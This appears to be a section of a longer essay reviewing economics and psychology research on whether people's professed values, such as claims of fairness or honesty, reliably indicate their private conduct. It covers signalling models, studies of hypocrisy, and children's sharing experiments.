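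A speaker whose claims to individual virtues aren't believed might still credibly rank them. Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh showing that a speaker may be able to convince listeners that one quantity is larger than another even when she couldn't convince them of the size of either. Listeners may discount Ruth's claims to be both honest and tactful. But if she says she is more honest than tactful, she gives up some credit for tact to get more for honesty, and people who are mainly tactful would rather say the opposite.

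Speakers also usually have some reason not to lie. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists three possible reasons: a penalty if somebody finds out, the effort of falsifying evidence, and a dislike of lying. He adds to Crawford and Sobel's model a loss to the speaker that grows with the size of the lie. In this model, almost everyone exaggerates and listeners allow for it, so they would underrate a speaker who described herself accurately.

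But people can exaggerate only up to the strongest claim available, so those with the most to boast about end up making the same claim. Stronger deterrents to lying bring reports closer to the truth, but some of this bunching remains however strong they are. If people rate the importance of fairness to them from 1 to 9, a learner may be able to correct the 5s and 6s for exaggeration, but can't tell which of the people who answered 9 value fairness more.

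### A worked illustration

Suppose 60% of a population keep a fairness norm in private and 40% break it. Professing the norm and being believed is worth 2 to anyone, but a breaker who professes it loses 10 if someone exposes her. Keepers have nothing to expose.

If the chance of exposure is p, a breaker who professes the norm can expect

2 − 10p,

and she gets 0 if she keeps quiet. She therefore professes it when p is below 0.2.

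When the risk is 0.15, a breaker gains 0.5 on average by professing the norm, so everyone professes it, which is called pooling. A listener who was 60% confident that a stranger keeps the norm is still 60% confident after hearing her endorse it. When the risk is 0.25, a breaker would lose 0.5 on average, so only keepers profess the norm, and the listener can be certain that a stranger who endorses it also keeps it. A fairly small change in the risk makes the same statement conclusive instead of uninformative.

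When the chance of exposure is 0.25, the threat of the penalty deters every breaker, so nobody incurs the 10. A signal can therefore be reliable without any loss to honest people. But the risk has to fall mainly on breakers. If malicious gossip falsely exposed keepers just as often, the same 0.25 chance would silence both groups.

In real populations, some people who keep a norm are too shy to profess it, and some who break it profess it anyway because they are reckless or think they won't be caught. Suppose that 90% of keepers and 30% of breakers profess the norm. In a group of 60 keepers and 40 breakers, 54 keepers and 12 breakers would profess it, so about 82% of those who profess the norm would keep it.

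| Case | Keepers who profess the norm | Breakers who profess it | Chance that someone who professes it keeps it | Chance that someone who stays silent keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure 0.15 | 100% | 100% | 60% | Nobody is silent |
| Chance of exposure 0.25 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mixed case | 90% | 30% | 82% | 18% |

How much a listener learns depends on the ratio between the rates at which keepers and non-keepers profess the norm. In the mixed case, keepers are three times as likely to speak up, so hearing someone endorse the norm raises the odds that they keep it from 60:40 to 180:40. If the two groups were almost equally likely to speak up, the listener would learn almost nothing.

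The sudden switch at 0.2 comes from treating belief as all or nothing. More realistically, the value of being believed rises with listeners' confidence, from 1.2 at 60% to 2 at 100%. At a 0.15 chance of exposure, a breaker who professes the norm loses 1.5 on average. If all the breakers professed it, each would gain only 1.2, so some stop. Listeners then become more confident in those who still profess it, until half of the breakers remain and confidence reaches 75%, which is worth 1.5. Partial information like this is probably more common than either extreme.

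### Commitment that is hard to fake

In his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, the economist Robert Frank disputes that people who break their professed values can state them as convincingly as people who keep them. Somebody who would feel guilty about cheating even when nobody could catch her is a valuable business partner, because she can be trusted in situations that contracts can't cover. Her guilt benefits her only if other people can recognise it, and Frank thinks they often can, because emotions affect the face, voice and skin in ways that are hard to control. He therefore thinks that having a conscience is often a better way to get the benefits of being trusted than faking one.

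A simple game shows that cooperators don't always benefit from checking their partners carefully. Two cooperators get 4 points each, and two cheaters get 2 each. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose cooperators can give up 1 point to look carefully and identify each other. A cooperator who does this gets 4 − 1 = 3. One who takes any partner gets 4h on average, where h is the share of cooperators, so looking carefully is worthwhile only if h is below 75%.

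The population settles at about 75% cooperators. When cooperators are scarcer than that, they check potential partners carefully and pair up with each other, which leaves the cheats to pair with one another and get a payoff of 2. Cooperators do better, so their share grows. When cooperators are more common, nobody checks and cheats do better. A minority of cheats always remains because most people are trustworthy enough not to need checking.

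Frank's argument depends on how well people can read each other, and the evidence is mixed. In a 1993 experiment by Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, students talked in small groups for up to half an hour and then predicted, better than chance, who would cooperate with them in a game like this one. But some groups could discuss the game and make promises, so students may have relied on what others said as well as how they looked. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed experiments on lie detection and found that people told lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of those experiments involved brief encounters with strangers, in which Frank's signs would be hardest to read.

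How someone decides may reveal more than her face does. In *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) studied people who cooperate without first working out whether it's worth it. In two experiments, participants were more likely to do this when others could see how they reached their decision. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more than people who calculated, and the uncalculating cooperators were in fact more trustworthy. Someone who would help only if it required little of her takes a risk by agreeing before she knows how much it will require, so this signal meets Spence's condition.

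### Believing one's own performance

In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers argued that if animals deceive each other, natural selection should favour those that can detect deception. It should then favour some self-deception, because a deceiver who doesn't know the truth can't give it away. William von Hippel and Trivers developed the idea in a 2011 article, adding that a liar has to keep the truth in mind while suppressing it, and that others can notice the effort.

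If Trivers is right, Frank's signs of sincerity are real but poor evidence of what somebody will do. Ruth could believe that she is fair, look and sound sincere, and still override the coin an hour later. A learner who had become good at spotting liars would not predict this, because Ruth would not be lying.

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of this in *Deception and self-deception* (2019). Participants took an intelligence test. Those then told that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well became more confident in their own performance, and more confident participants were more persuasive. This is good evidence that people come to believe what they will need to convince others of. However, the experiment concerned intelligence, not morality, and half-believing that one did well on a test has no later drawbacks.

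Moral self-deception may make a statement of values partly true. People who believe they are fair may feel obliged to act fairly when the situation leaves no room for excuses. The participants who cheated on the coin flip in Batson's experiments seem, as a group, to have been only partly convinced that they had been fair.

### Good deeds for show, and for oneself

Frank and Trivers concentrate on how convincing the sender is. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, look at what an audience can infer from a good deed when the person may have had several reasons for it. In their model, she chooses how much good to do, a, to make this sum as large as possible:

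(v_a + v_y·y)·a − C(a) + μ_a·E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y·E(v_y | a, y)

The term v_a is how much she cares about the good deed itself, and v_y is how much she cares about money. If somebody pays her y per unit of good, she gets v_a + v_y·y from each unit. C(a) is how much of a burden the effort is to her. These terms would matter even if nobody found out what she did.

The remaining terms are about her image. E(v_a | a, y) is how much observers think she cares about the cause, given what she did and what she got for it, and E(v_y | a, y) is how greedy they think she is. She wants the first to be high and the second low. Each of the weights μ_a and μ_y is the product of how visible her action is and how much she minds what people think.

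Observers see only the deed, which reflects all of these motives added together. A payment therefore makes a good deed less informative. If caring and greed are unrelated in the population, and people don't differ in how much they mind about their image, the weight that observers should give the deed as evidence of caring is

1 / (1 + y²·σ_y²/σ_a²),

where σ_y and σ_a measure how much people differ in greed and in caring. With no payment, the weight is 1. With a payment of 1 and equal variation in both traits, it falls to a half.

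Bénabou and Tirole apply their model to an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of women and 28% of men agreed. When the researchers offered about $7, the share of women fell to 30%, while the share of men rose to 37%, an increase that was not statistically significant. When people could pass the money on to a charity, 53% of women agreed. The model would explain these results if women care more than men about seeming compassionate. This assumption is made to fit the results, but without it one would need another explanation for why the drop among women disappeared when they could give the money away.

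Publicity has a similar drawback when some people care about their image much more than others. Making good deeds more visible encourages people to do them, but it also makes observers suspect that the deeds are for show. In one version of the model, the incentive grows only with the cube root of visibility once visibility is high, so an audience eight times as large only doubles the incentive. This may be why people most admire anonymous donations, which make up less than 1% of the total in the studies that Bénabou and Tirole cite.

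The same equation describes self-image if the observer is the person herself at a later time. She will remember what she did more easily than why she did it, so she judges her motives by her actions, as a stranger would. This would give Ruth a reason to flip a coin when she is alone. But the model assumes that she draws sensible conclusions from what she remembers, so if she remembers losing the flip and taking the good task anyway, she should think no better of herself than if she had never flipped. The theory therefore explains a private coin flip only if she can forget how it landed or avoid thinking about it.

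A survey they cite of about 1,300 people suggests that concern for image may affect what people say as well as what they do. Asked what mattered to them in a car, people put environmental performance near the top and social status near the bottom. Asked what mattered to their neighbours or compatriots, they gave nearly the reverse order. Interviews with car dealers gave results in between. Because the survey was anonymous, respondents may have been trying to look good to themselves as much as to the researchers.

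### Condemning other people

People also profess values by objecting when others violate them. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (2016), Jillian Jordan and her colleagues proposed that punishing a wrongdoer who hasn't harmed you can show that you are trustworthy. In an example from Live Science's *The Evolution of Moral Outrage (Op-Ed)*, Dan tells off his colleague Ted for going on Facebook at work. Charlotte, who sees this, may conclude that Dan wouldn't slack off himself.

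Dan could be a slacker who enjoys telling people off, so the signal works only if trustworthy people lose less by punishing than others do. Jordan and colleagues argue that they do, because people who benefit from being trustworthy tend, for the same reasons, to benefit from deterring selfishness. Dan's boss, for example, might reward him both for working hard and for keeping others at work. An employee whom the boss never rewards has less reason to confront Ted.

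In one set of experiments, participants played games for money in which they could pay to punish a selfish stranger. Other players then trusted punishers with more money than non-punishers, and the punishers did return more. When participants could also help somebody directly, fewer of them punished, and punishment became a weaker sign of trustworthiness, while helping remained a strong one. One would expect this if people choose the most convincing signal available.

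In *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation*, Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman (2021) found across 24 studies with 21,296 participants that people preferred to cooperate with those who compensated victims over those who punished wrongdoers, even when they were inclined to punish wrongdoers themselves. Compensating was also an honest signal, because the people who did it scored lower on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.

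The punishers in Jordan's games gave up money. Condemning a stranger online usually involves no such sacrifice and may win approval, so the result doesn't automatically apply to it. The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke discuss such talk in *Moral Grandstanding* (2016). They define grandstanding as a contribution to public moral discussion made largely to convince others that the speaker is morally respectable. Grandstanders pile on after others have made the point, invent moral problems, and try to outdo each other's outrage. Tosi and Warmke think this makes people cynical about moral talk, exhausts their capacity for outrage, and pushes groups towards extremes.

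Their account of people outdoing one another resembles Kartik's account of exaggeration. If everybody calls a minor wrong an atrocity, listeners will discount the word, and somebody who accurately calls it a minor wrong will seem not to care. This harms sincere and moderate speakers, who must either exaggerate too or be misread.

In his reply, *Virtue signalling is virtuous* (*Synthese*), Neil Levy argues that signalling is a normal function of moral talk, that people who signal their virtue are often sincere, and that their signals are useful evidence. When many people confidently condemn something, a listener has some reason to think that it is wrong. On this view, a person who repeats a condemnation others have already made still adds evidence, because the number of objectors matters.

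Levy is right that a wish to look good doesn't make a statement false or its speaker insincere. But people who pile on have usually seen what others think, so their objections add little evidence. Tosi and Warmke's definition of moral grandstanding also has a weakness, since it depends on motives that listeners can't see. Two people may post the same condemnation, one to impress and one out of anger. How much a listener can learn from the post depends on who else would have written it.

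### Whether professed values are cheap talk

Ruth's statement that a coin flip is fair is about as close to cheap talk as real speech gets. Other professed values can carry more information, for any of three reasons.

A statement of values can carry information when backing it up is harder for people who don't hold the value. A pacifist who goes to prison rather than fight has given good evidence of her pacifism, because few people would accept prison for a belief they don't hold. Anthropologists call acts like this credibility-enhancing displays. The evidence is much weaker if she would have preferred prison to the front line whatever her beliefs, even though she serves the same sentence.

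The risk of exposure deters false claims if the chance of being found out, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the gain from being believed. In the worked illustration, raising the loss from 10 to 40 would reduce the necessary chance of exposure from 20% to 5%. A politician whose colleagues and staff watch her for years may face that risk, unlike a stranger at a party. The loss also depends on listeners thinking worse of someone who makes a false claim than of someone who makes none, and experiments on people's dislike of hypocrites suggest that they do.

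Finally, the speaker may want the listener to know the truth. Flatmates drawing up a list of chores do better if each admits which kinds of unfairness bother her most. Shared interest can make a statement informative even if it takes no effort or sacrifice to make. That shared interest usually disappears when the topic changes from what Ruth wants to how good she is.

Even when all of these are missing, a statement of values carries a little information because people tend to dislike lying. Abeler's group found that most people lie less than they could. Many people may therefore be reluctant to claim a value they know they don't hold. This reluctance doesn't stop people who have deceived themselves, since they aren't lying.

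If professed values carried no information, people who profess a value more strongly would not act on it more often when nobody seems to be looking. The coin experiments give mixed results. Self-reports didn't predict who would obey Batson's coin, but they helped predict who would cheat on Dong's rigged draw. The claim that professed values carry no information is probably false. The results better fit a weaker claim, that such statements are slight evidence of private conduct when they require no sacrifice and nobody can check them.

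### What everyone's saying the same thing reveals

When the chance of exposure is 0.15, everyone in the illustration professes the fairness norm, so a listener cannot tell from a profession whether the speaker keeps it. She can still learn what both keepers and breakers believe their audience rewards. Breakers risk exposure only because they expect a reward of 2 for seeming fair, and they would profess toughness if the audience admired that instead.

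A newcomer could learn more by listening to the same person with different audiences. If Ruth praises equal shares to her colleagues and winning to her old teammates, the difference probably reflects what each group rewards. Any view she expresses to both groups is more likely to be her own.

Silence also becomes more informative as more people profess a value. In Bénabou and Tirole's terms, doing what almost everyone does brings little honour, while failing to do it brings heavy stigma, because only the most extreme people still abstain. Once nearly everybody endorses a norm, the few who don't look worse, which pushes more people to endorse it whether or not they agree. A community can therefore keep professing a norm that many of its members would privately drop.

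People may also be wrong about what their audience will reward. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women's right to work outside the home but greatly underestimated how many others did. Learning the true figure made the men more willing to help their wives look for work. A newcomer who relied on what these men thought it safe to say would have learned what they expected others to approve of, but would have been wrong about their values.

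## Why false claims of virtue are punished

In the worked illustration, someone who professes the fairness norm and breaks it loses 10 if others find out, while someone who breaks it without professing it loses nothing. The threat of this loss can keep statements honest only if people do treat the two differently, and it isn't obvious why they should. Both have been unfair, and the first at least endorsed the right standard.

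In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) propose that condemning a wrong implies that one doesn't commit it. On their account, people resent hypocrites for gaining a good reputation they haven't earned.

### What condemning a wrong implies

*We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the first of five studies, in which 619 online participants read about a runner who took performance-enhancing drugs, a student who cheated in an exam, an employee who missed a team deadline and a hiker who had an affair. In each story, either the character whom participants would later judge or somebody else condemned the wrong. Some versions also revealed how the judged character behaved. Condemning the wrong made the character seem more trustworthy and likeable, but only when participants knew nothing about her own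 conduct, as one would expect if they treated her words as evidence of how she behaved.

In the second study, condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than saying that she didn't commit it. This is odd, because the denial is the more precise claim. Perhaps a denial sounds boastful or defensive, while a condemnation lets listeners infer for themselves that she doesn't commit the wrong.

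The third study, with 451 participants, compared hypocrites with liars. In one story, Becky hears that an acquaintance downloads music illegally. Depending on the version, she says this is morally wrong, she says she doesn't do it herself, or the story includes no answer from her. She then downloads music illegally. In other stories, the characters dodged jury duty, ignored a call from their mother, or wasted paper by printing on only one side.

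On a sliding scale where higher was better, characters who had said nothing averaged 44.8, liars 36.2 and hypocrites 32.1. The gap between hypocrites and liars was small (d = 0.26), while the gap between hypocrites and those who had said nothing works out at about d = 0.8. Becky may be sincere when she condemns downloading, and so may have said nothing false, but participants still judged her at least as harshly as the version of Becky who lied.

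A student replication with 338 people found nearly the same gap between hypocrites and silent wrongdoers, 12 points compared with 13 in the original. The gap between hypocrites and liars was only 1.5 points, down from 4. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out the original figure, so it is uncertain whether people dislike hypocrites more than liars. The threat in the illustration depends only on the gap between hypocrites and silent wrongdoers.

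The last two studies tested how people judge hypocrites who confess. Participants judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned a wrong but admitted that they sometimes committed it, no worse than people who committed the same wrong without condemning it. Admitting to an unrelated but equally serious wrong didn't help, so participants weren't simply rewarding honesty. Jordan concludes that the false signal explains all of people's dislike of hypocrites.

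The studies don't rule out another explanation. Some philosophers think that hypocrites do wrong by blaming others for things they excuse in themselves, which treats other people as less than equals. An honest hypocrite doesn't excuse herself, so this theory also predicts that people will forgive her, and that confessing to something unrelated won't help. It is less able to explain the first two studies, which show that condemnation improves the speaker's reputation, because it doesn't cover reputation.

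### Hypocrisy without an audience

False signals do not seem to be the whole explanation, because people can also seem hypocritical for behaving better in private than in public. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* (O'Connor, Effron and Lucas, 2020) reports seven experiments with 3,468 participants of 64 nationalities, who read about people in "sin industries" who secretly did good deeds. For example, participants thought a tobacco seller was more hypocritical if he gave money anonymously to an anti-smoking cause than if he gave it to an anti-obesity cause. Those who saw more hypocrisy praised his donation less.

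O'Connor and colleagues argue that hypocrites claim a moral benefit they don't deserve. The benefit can be looking virtuous to others, as in Jordan's cases, or feeling virtuous. Participants inferred that the tobacco seller was trying to ease his conscience, which seemed hypocritical to them when it worked.

Another possible explanation is that giving to an anti-smoking cause suggests he knows how harmful his work is and does it anyway. But he would know this just as well if the donation left him feeling guilty, and participants seem to have minded more when it relieved his guilt. The theory about unequal blame doesn't apply to him either, because he isn't blaming anybody.

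This broader account also covers Ruth, who is alone when she overrides the coin. She deceives no one else, but if she feels fair because she flipped it, she has a clear conscience that she didn't earn. Disapproving of people like Ruth and the tobacco seller, however, can't do much to make public statements more reliable, since neither has told anyone anything. Such disapproval may even discourage some people from giving.

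Hypocrisy can also have practical consequences. O'Connor and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which participants were less likely to hire an applicant who had committed a minor wrong, and more likely to offer a lower wage, when the wrong seemed hypocritical. Other studies they cite found that people are more lenient when the bad conduct came before the good advice, because the person seems to have reformed. A learner who finds a mismatch between words and conduct therefore also needs to know which came first.

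### How a norm against hypocrisy can make talk reliable

*The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* (Jeffers and Schaefer, 2025) uses a signalling game to show what this dislike might achieve. In its example, a vegan organisation is hiring for a comfortable job. The applicant knows whether she is a committed vegan or a meat-eater, but the employer knows only the share of vegans among applicants, p. She says either that she is a vegan or that she thinks eating meat is acceptable, and the employer then decides whether to hire her.

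Any applicant gets 1 if she is hired and 0 if she isn't. The employer gets 1 for hiring a vegan, 0 for hiring a meat-eater and *a* for hiring nobody, where *a* is between 0 and 1.

Suppose first that lying has no consequences. Both types say they are vegan, since this can only help, and the employer learns nothing. Hiring is worth p on average, so he hires only if p is greater than a. If 60% of applicants are vegans and hiring nobody is worth 0.7, he hires nobody. Even the vegans don't get the job, because they can't prove they are telling the truth.

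Now suppose that the community condemns hypocrites, so that a false claim has a cost, c. A meat-eater who claims to be vegan can get at most 1 − c. If c is greater than 1, this is less than the 0 she gets by telling the truth, so only vegans say they are vegan, which is a separating outcome. The employer can hire everyone who says so, and his average payoff rises from 0.7 to

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

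The vegans now get the job, and nobody pays the penalty because nobody lies.

Jeffers and Schaefer find that when c, the cost of a false claim, is below 1, signals are unreliable in any outcome where the employer cooperates. This conclusion seems too strong if the employer can hire some self-declared vegans and turn others away at random. Suppose that c is 0.5 and that liars bear this cost whether or not they get the job. If the employer hires half of those who say they are vegan, a meat-eater gains nothing on average by lying. The outcome is stable when about 64% of meat-eaters lie, which makes 70% of self-declared vegans genuine. A weak norm against hypocrisy therefore still helps vegans, since half of them are hired instead of none.

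The cost c is an expected loss, like the threat of exposure in the earlier illustration. It varies from person to person, as Jeffers and Schaefer point out, because some people care much more about their reputation than others do. So the same statement is better evidence when it comes from someone who is easily embarrassed.

A norm against false claims of virtue can be too harsh. Jeffers and Schaefer argue that blaming people has downsides, which grow with the severity of the blame. A harsh norm can also deter honest people, who sometimes lapse or face false accusations. Suppose that claiming to be vegan brings a benefit of 1, that a meat-eater who makes the claim has a 25% chance of exposure, and that a sincere vegan has a 10% chance of a visible lapse or a false accusation. The penalty has to be more than 4 to deter the meat-eater (0.25 × 4 = 1), but above 10 it deters the sincere vegan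 too (0.1 × 10 = 1).

The model also helps to explain two odd features of how people judge hypocrisy. Good words usually improve a person's reputation, but people think worse of an employer who discriminates in hiring if he has also condemned racism. People also condemn hypocrites when they object to neither the words nor the conduct. For example, many of those who attack Al Gore for flying on jets while campaigning on the environment have no objection to jets. Both features make sense if the judgement serves to penalise the mismatch between words and conduct. If good words partly offset bad conduct, the penalty for false claims would shrink, and more people would make them.

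Gore's critics probably aren't trying to protect the reliability of moral talk. Jeffers and Schaefer reply that a norm can serve a purpose that nobody has in mind, and that even accusations made in bad faith may deter others from hypocrisy. But selective accusations make the penalty uneven. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that people are most likely to point out inconsistency when they want to dismiss a message that threatens them. If so, speakers who tell their audience what it wants to hear are less likely to be accused, and a learner should be warier of professed values that flatter the listeners. Jeffers and Schaefer suggest giving extra credit to people who expose hypocrisy on their own side.

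The model shows that a norm against hypocrisy could make moral talk more reliable, but not that people have the norm for this reason. The philosopher Piovarchy makes a related argument that hypocritical blame threatens a signalling system people need to track each other's commitments. Schaefer describes his paper as a first step, with experiments to follow, in University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025). Jeffers and Schaefer treat the norm as nearly universal, while Effron, Markus and colleagues propose that culture affects how hypocritical a mismatch seems. If culture does have this effect, the same statement could be good evidence in one country and poor evidence in another.

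### The penalty for admitting exceptions

*On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) found that professing only what one practises can be worse for a speaker's reputation than hypocrisy. Its six studies, with 3,545 participants in total, compared people who say lying is never okay with people who say it sometimes is.

Few people privately believe that lying is never okay. In a pilot study with 154 people in a university laboratory, 10% said they held this view, and 6% said that they never lie. When asked what they would say to gain the public's trust, 29% chose "never" okay. If everyone who held this view would also profess it, about two in three of those professing it wouldn't believe it. Still, most people would not go that far in public, and the most common answer was that lying is "rarely" okay.

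In one experiment, 564 Americans read about a fictional candidate from their own party. In two versions, an interviewer asked him about honesty, and he said either that it is never okay for a politician to lie or that it sometimes is. In a third version, nobody asked him. Participants rated him on a scale from 1 to 7, learned that he had lied about where his campaign money came from, and rated him again.

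| What the candidate said about lying | Willingness to vote for him, before and after the lie came out | How moral he seemed, before and after | How hypocritical he seemed, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never okay | 4.80, then 3.05 | 4.92, then 2.79 | 5.66 |
| Sometimes okay | 2.41, then 1.86 | 2.54, then 1.96 | 4.97 |
| Nothing | 4.72, then 3.24 | 4.65, then 2.94 | 5.24 |

The candidate who said "never" lost the most support when the lie came out, but he had started far ahead of the candidate who admitted that politicians sometimes lie. Even after his exposure, people were more willing to vote for him (3.05) than they had been to vote for the candid one before anybody knew of a lie (2.41). By these averages, candour would be the worse strategy even if exposure were certain.

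Saying nothing worked about as well as saying "never". This seems to conflict with Jordan's results, in which hypocrites did much worse than silent wrongdoers. Huppert and colleagues suggest that people may assume everybody endorses honesty unless told otherwise, which would explain why the silent candidate seemed more hypocritical than the candid one. The results may also differ because Becky's download was private, while the candidate lied publicly about himself and so sent a false signal whatever he had said about honesty.

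The penalty for admitting exceptions also applies to unselfish lies and to people who aren't politicians. In another experiment, 600 participants judged somebody who had lied in a game, losing money to benefit another player. They thought worse of a liar who had said that lying is sometimes okay than of one who had said it never is (d = 0.42), whether they learned of the statement before or after the lie. Other studies found the same penalty even among participants who themselves thought that lying is sometimes okay. The penalty was smaller for people who said that lying is "rarely" okay.

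Huppert and colleagues explain these judgements by how much participants expected the speaker to lie in future. Participants expected more lying from someone who said lying is sometimes acceptable, and this expectation affected their ratings more than hypocrisy did. The expectation may be reasonable, since people who lie a lot have more reason to call lying acceptable. But the experiments did not test whether such speakers actually lie more. Nearly everyone in the laboratory pilot admitted to lying at least occasionally, so the candid speakers may have differed from other people mainly in being open about it.

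Jordan's honest hypocrites also admitted to bad conduct, but they were not judged more harshly for it. The difference may be that they kept the standard and admitted falling short of it, whereas Huppert's candid speakers lowered the standard. "Lying is wrong, and I sometimes do it" might therefore be judged less harshly than "lying is sometimes okay". The two sets of experiments used different wrongs and stories, so this comparison is only suggestive.

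Officials seem to understand these incentives. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Huppert reports that local government officials across the United States expected constituents to trust them more if they lied after endorsing absolute honesty than if they lied after admitting to a flexible view. Someone who learned a community's values only from its officials' speeches would wrongly conclude that people there never accept lying.

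### When listeners cannot check

In all of these experiments, the researchers told participants what the character had done. Ruth's listeners can't see how the coin landed, so she can expect to lose nothing by ignoring it, however much they despise hypocrites. Their dislike may even make flipping the coin more attractive, since it lets her appear to practise what she professes. That would fit the finding by Batson's group that more participants flipped the coin when told that their partner would find out how they had decided.

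People readily condemn others when they don't expect anyone to check their own record. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* uses data from 61 people who chose between earning more money and sparing a stranger electric shocks. At least a week later, they rated how blameworthy it was for somebody else to make the harmful choice, without knowing that they had faced the same options. Many blamed others for choices they had made themselves. The sample is small, but the result suggests that condemnation is a weak sign of good conduct when nobody checks.

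## What children say, do and copy

Adults who cheat on a private coin flip usually let others, and to some extent themselves, think that they were fair. Young children often don't hide their unfairness. They say that two children should get the same number of stickers, then keep most of them in front of the adult who asked. Children also learn what is right from adults whose words and conduct may conflict.

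### Knowing the rule and breaking it

In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave four scented stickers to each of 102 children aged three to eight who were visiting a Boston museum. With the experimenter watching, 58 of them could put any number in an envelope for a child who would come later. The other 44 said how many they should share, and guessed how many an earlier child had shared with them. In a second study, 59 more children predicted how many they would share. The table shows the average answers, out of four stickers.

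| Age | Said they should share | Predicted they would share | Actually shared | Guessed that another child had shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 2.82 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 | 2.20 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 | 2.25 |

Children of every age said they should share about half of their stickers, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds came close to doing so. The children who had shared also said how many stickers another child should have given them. Among the three- and four-year-olds, 70% had given fewer than that themselves, compared with 24% of the seven- and eight-year-olds.

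Smith and colleagues could rule out some explanations. The younger children didn't exempt themselves from the rule, and they didn't expect others to be stingy, although they may have been hoping for stickers when they guessed. Weak self-control doesn't seem to explain the gap. Some children played games that required them to hold back an impulse, such as saying "day" when shown a picture of the moon, and those who did better were no more generous once the researchers controlled for age. The younger children also predicted that they would give less than half, so they didn't set out to be fair and then give in at the last moment.

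Smith and colleagues conclude that children know the norm from about three but give it more weight as they grow up. Among children who gave a clear reason when asked why they had shared as they did, 20% of the youngest and 81% of the oldest mentioned fairness or kindness. These answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a child who has just kept all four stickers can hardly say she did it to be fair, so her reason may only describe her choice, not explain it.

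### Why this is hard to call a performance

A four-year-old who says that she should share two stickers but expects to share one has told her audience that she will do less than she should. She keeps the extra sticker but does not appear fair, so she is not a hypocrite in Batson's sense.

In these studies, though, one group of children said what they should do and another predicted what they would do, so "I should but I won't" combines the answers of different children. The evidence from individual children is that many kept most of their stickers in front of the experimenter and, a few minutes later, told her that somebody else should have shared more. They almost certainly knew that she had noticed how much they kept.

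Overpowered integrity doesn't fit well either, because it requires an intention to be fair. Hare's account of "ought" in inverted commas fits better, since a small child who says she should share half may be reporting what adults approve of. Or she may accept the rule as one consideration among several but want the stickers more. In that case she would not be weak-willed in Davidson's sense, because she never judged that sharing was best, all things considered.

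A child may also think the sharing rule doesn't fully apply, because the researchers had told the children that the stickers belonged to them. *The developmental origins of fairness* (Blake, McAuliffe and Warneken, 2014) describes experiments in which three-year-olds who worked together for rewards shared them equally without prompting, while those who worked side by side and got their rewards separately accepted unequal amounts. Children depart most from what they know is fair when they receive a windfall, and Batson's participants also received one.

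### What changes at about eight

Greed alone doesn't explain why younger children keep more. In another experiment that Blake and colleagues describe, two children who were strangers sat face to face while an experimenter put sweets on a tray for each. One child could pull one handle to deliver the sweets or a second handle to make sure that neither child got any. Children aged four to seven refused one sweet when the other child would get four, even though this left them with nothing, but they accepted when they were the ones getting four. At about eight, children began to refuse this too, giving up four sweets so that neither child had more.

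Blake and colleagues suggest that the change occurs either because eight-year-olds have come to see fairness as obligatory or because they care more about seeming fair. Alex Shaw and colleagues tested the second explanation in 2014 with a version of Batson's coin. Children aged six to 11 assigned a good prize and a bad one to themselves and another child, either by deciding or by flipping a coin in private. Older children were much more likely to flip the coin but got the good prize just as often as younger ones, so in Batson's terms they had acquired the motive to appear moral.

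They must have learned more than that. Smith and colleagues cite two studies in which children shared more equally with age even when they chose in private or the experimenter covered her eyes. Sharing stickers also differs from flipping a coin, because a child who keeps three of four stickers can't pretend, even to herself, that she shared equally. Children probably learn both things at around the same age, and which one shows in a child's conduct depends on whether she has an excuse.

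### Adults who preach one thing and practise another

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists studied what children learn from inconsistent adults by varying an adult's words and actions separately. In *Preaching and Practicing*, Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes (1967) varied whether an adult taught children a strict or lenient standard for rewarding themselves, and whether the adult followed a strict or lenient one. Children kept most closely to the strict standard when the adult both taught and followed it.

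James Bryan's *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (1968) reported an experiment in which 38 boys and 53 girls watched an adult either donate gift certificates to the needy or refuse to. Bryan also varied what the adult said about giving, so some children saw an adult preach charity but refuse to donate. In 1970, he and Nancy Walbek reported further experiments of this kind, in which the adult's example affected how much children gave but the preaching had little effect.

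Florida Tech's *Children & Generosity* describes a 1975 experiment in which J. Philippe Rushton had 140 children aged seven to 11 watch an adult play a game for tokens. The adult set a generous or selfish example and sometimes also preached. The children could then give away some of their own winnings. The adult's example influenced them more than preaching did, and its effect was still visible when Rushton tested them again eight weeks later.

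A selfish adult shows a child that keeping the money is allowed, and the child can act on this without changing her mind about whether giving is good. The delayed test makes it less likely that the children were only pleasing an adult who had just left the room, but they may still have remembered how people play that game. An adult's example also does not always have an effect. In one experiment with 54 kindergarten children and 54 sixth-graders, neither the adult's words nor behaviour significantly affected donations.

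Preaching can also be more effective than these results suggest. Children gave more of their earnings anonymously after an adult had talked about how the recipients would feel, which an instruction to be generous doesn't mention. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Overheard conversations can influence children’s generosity*, studied children who overheard adults judging other people. Overheard remarks may persuade because the speaker doesn't seem to be trying to teach the child anything.

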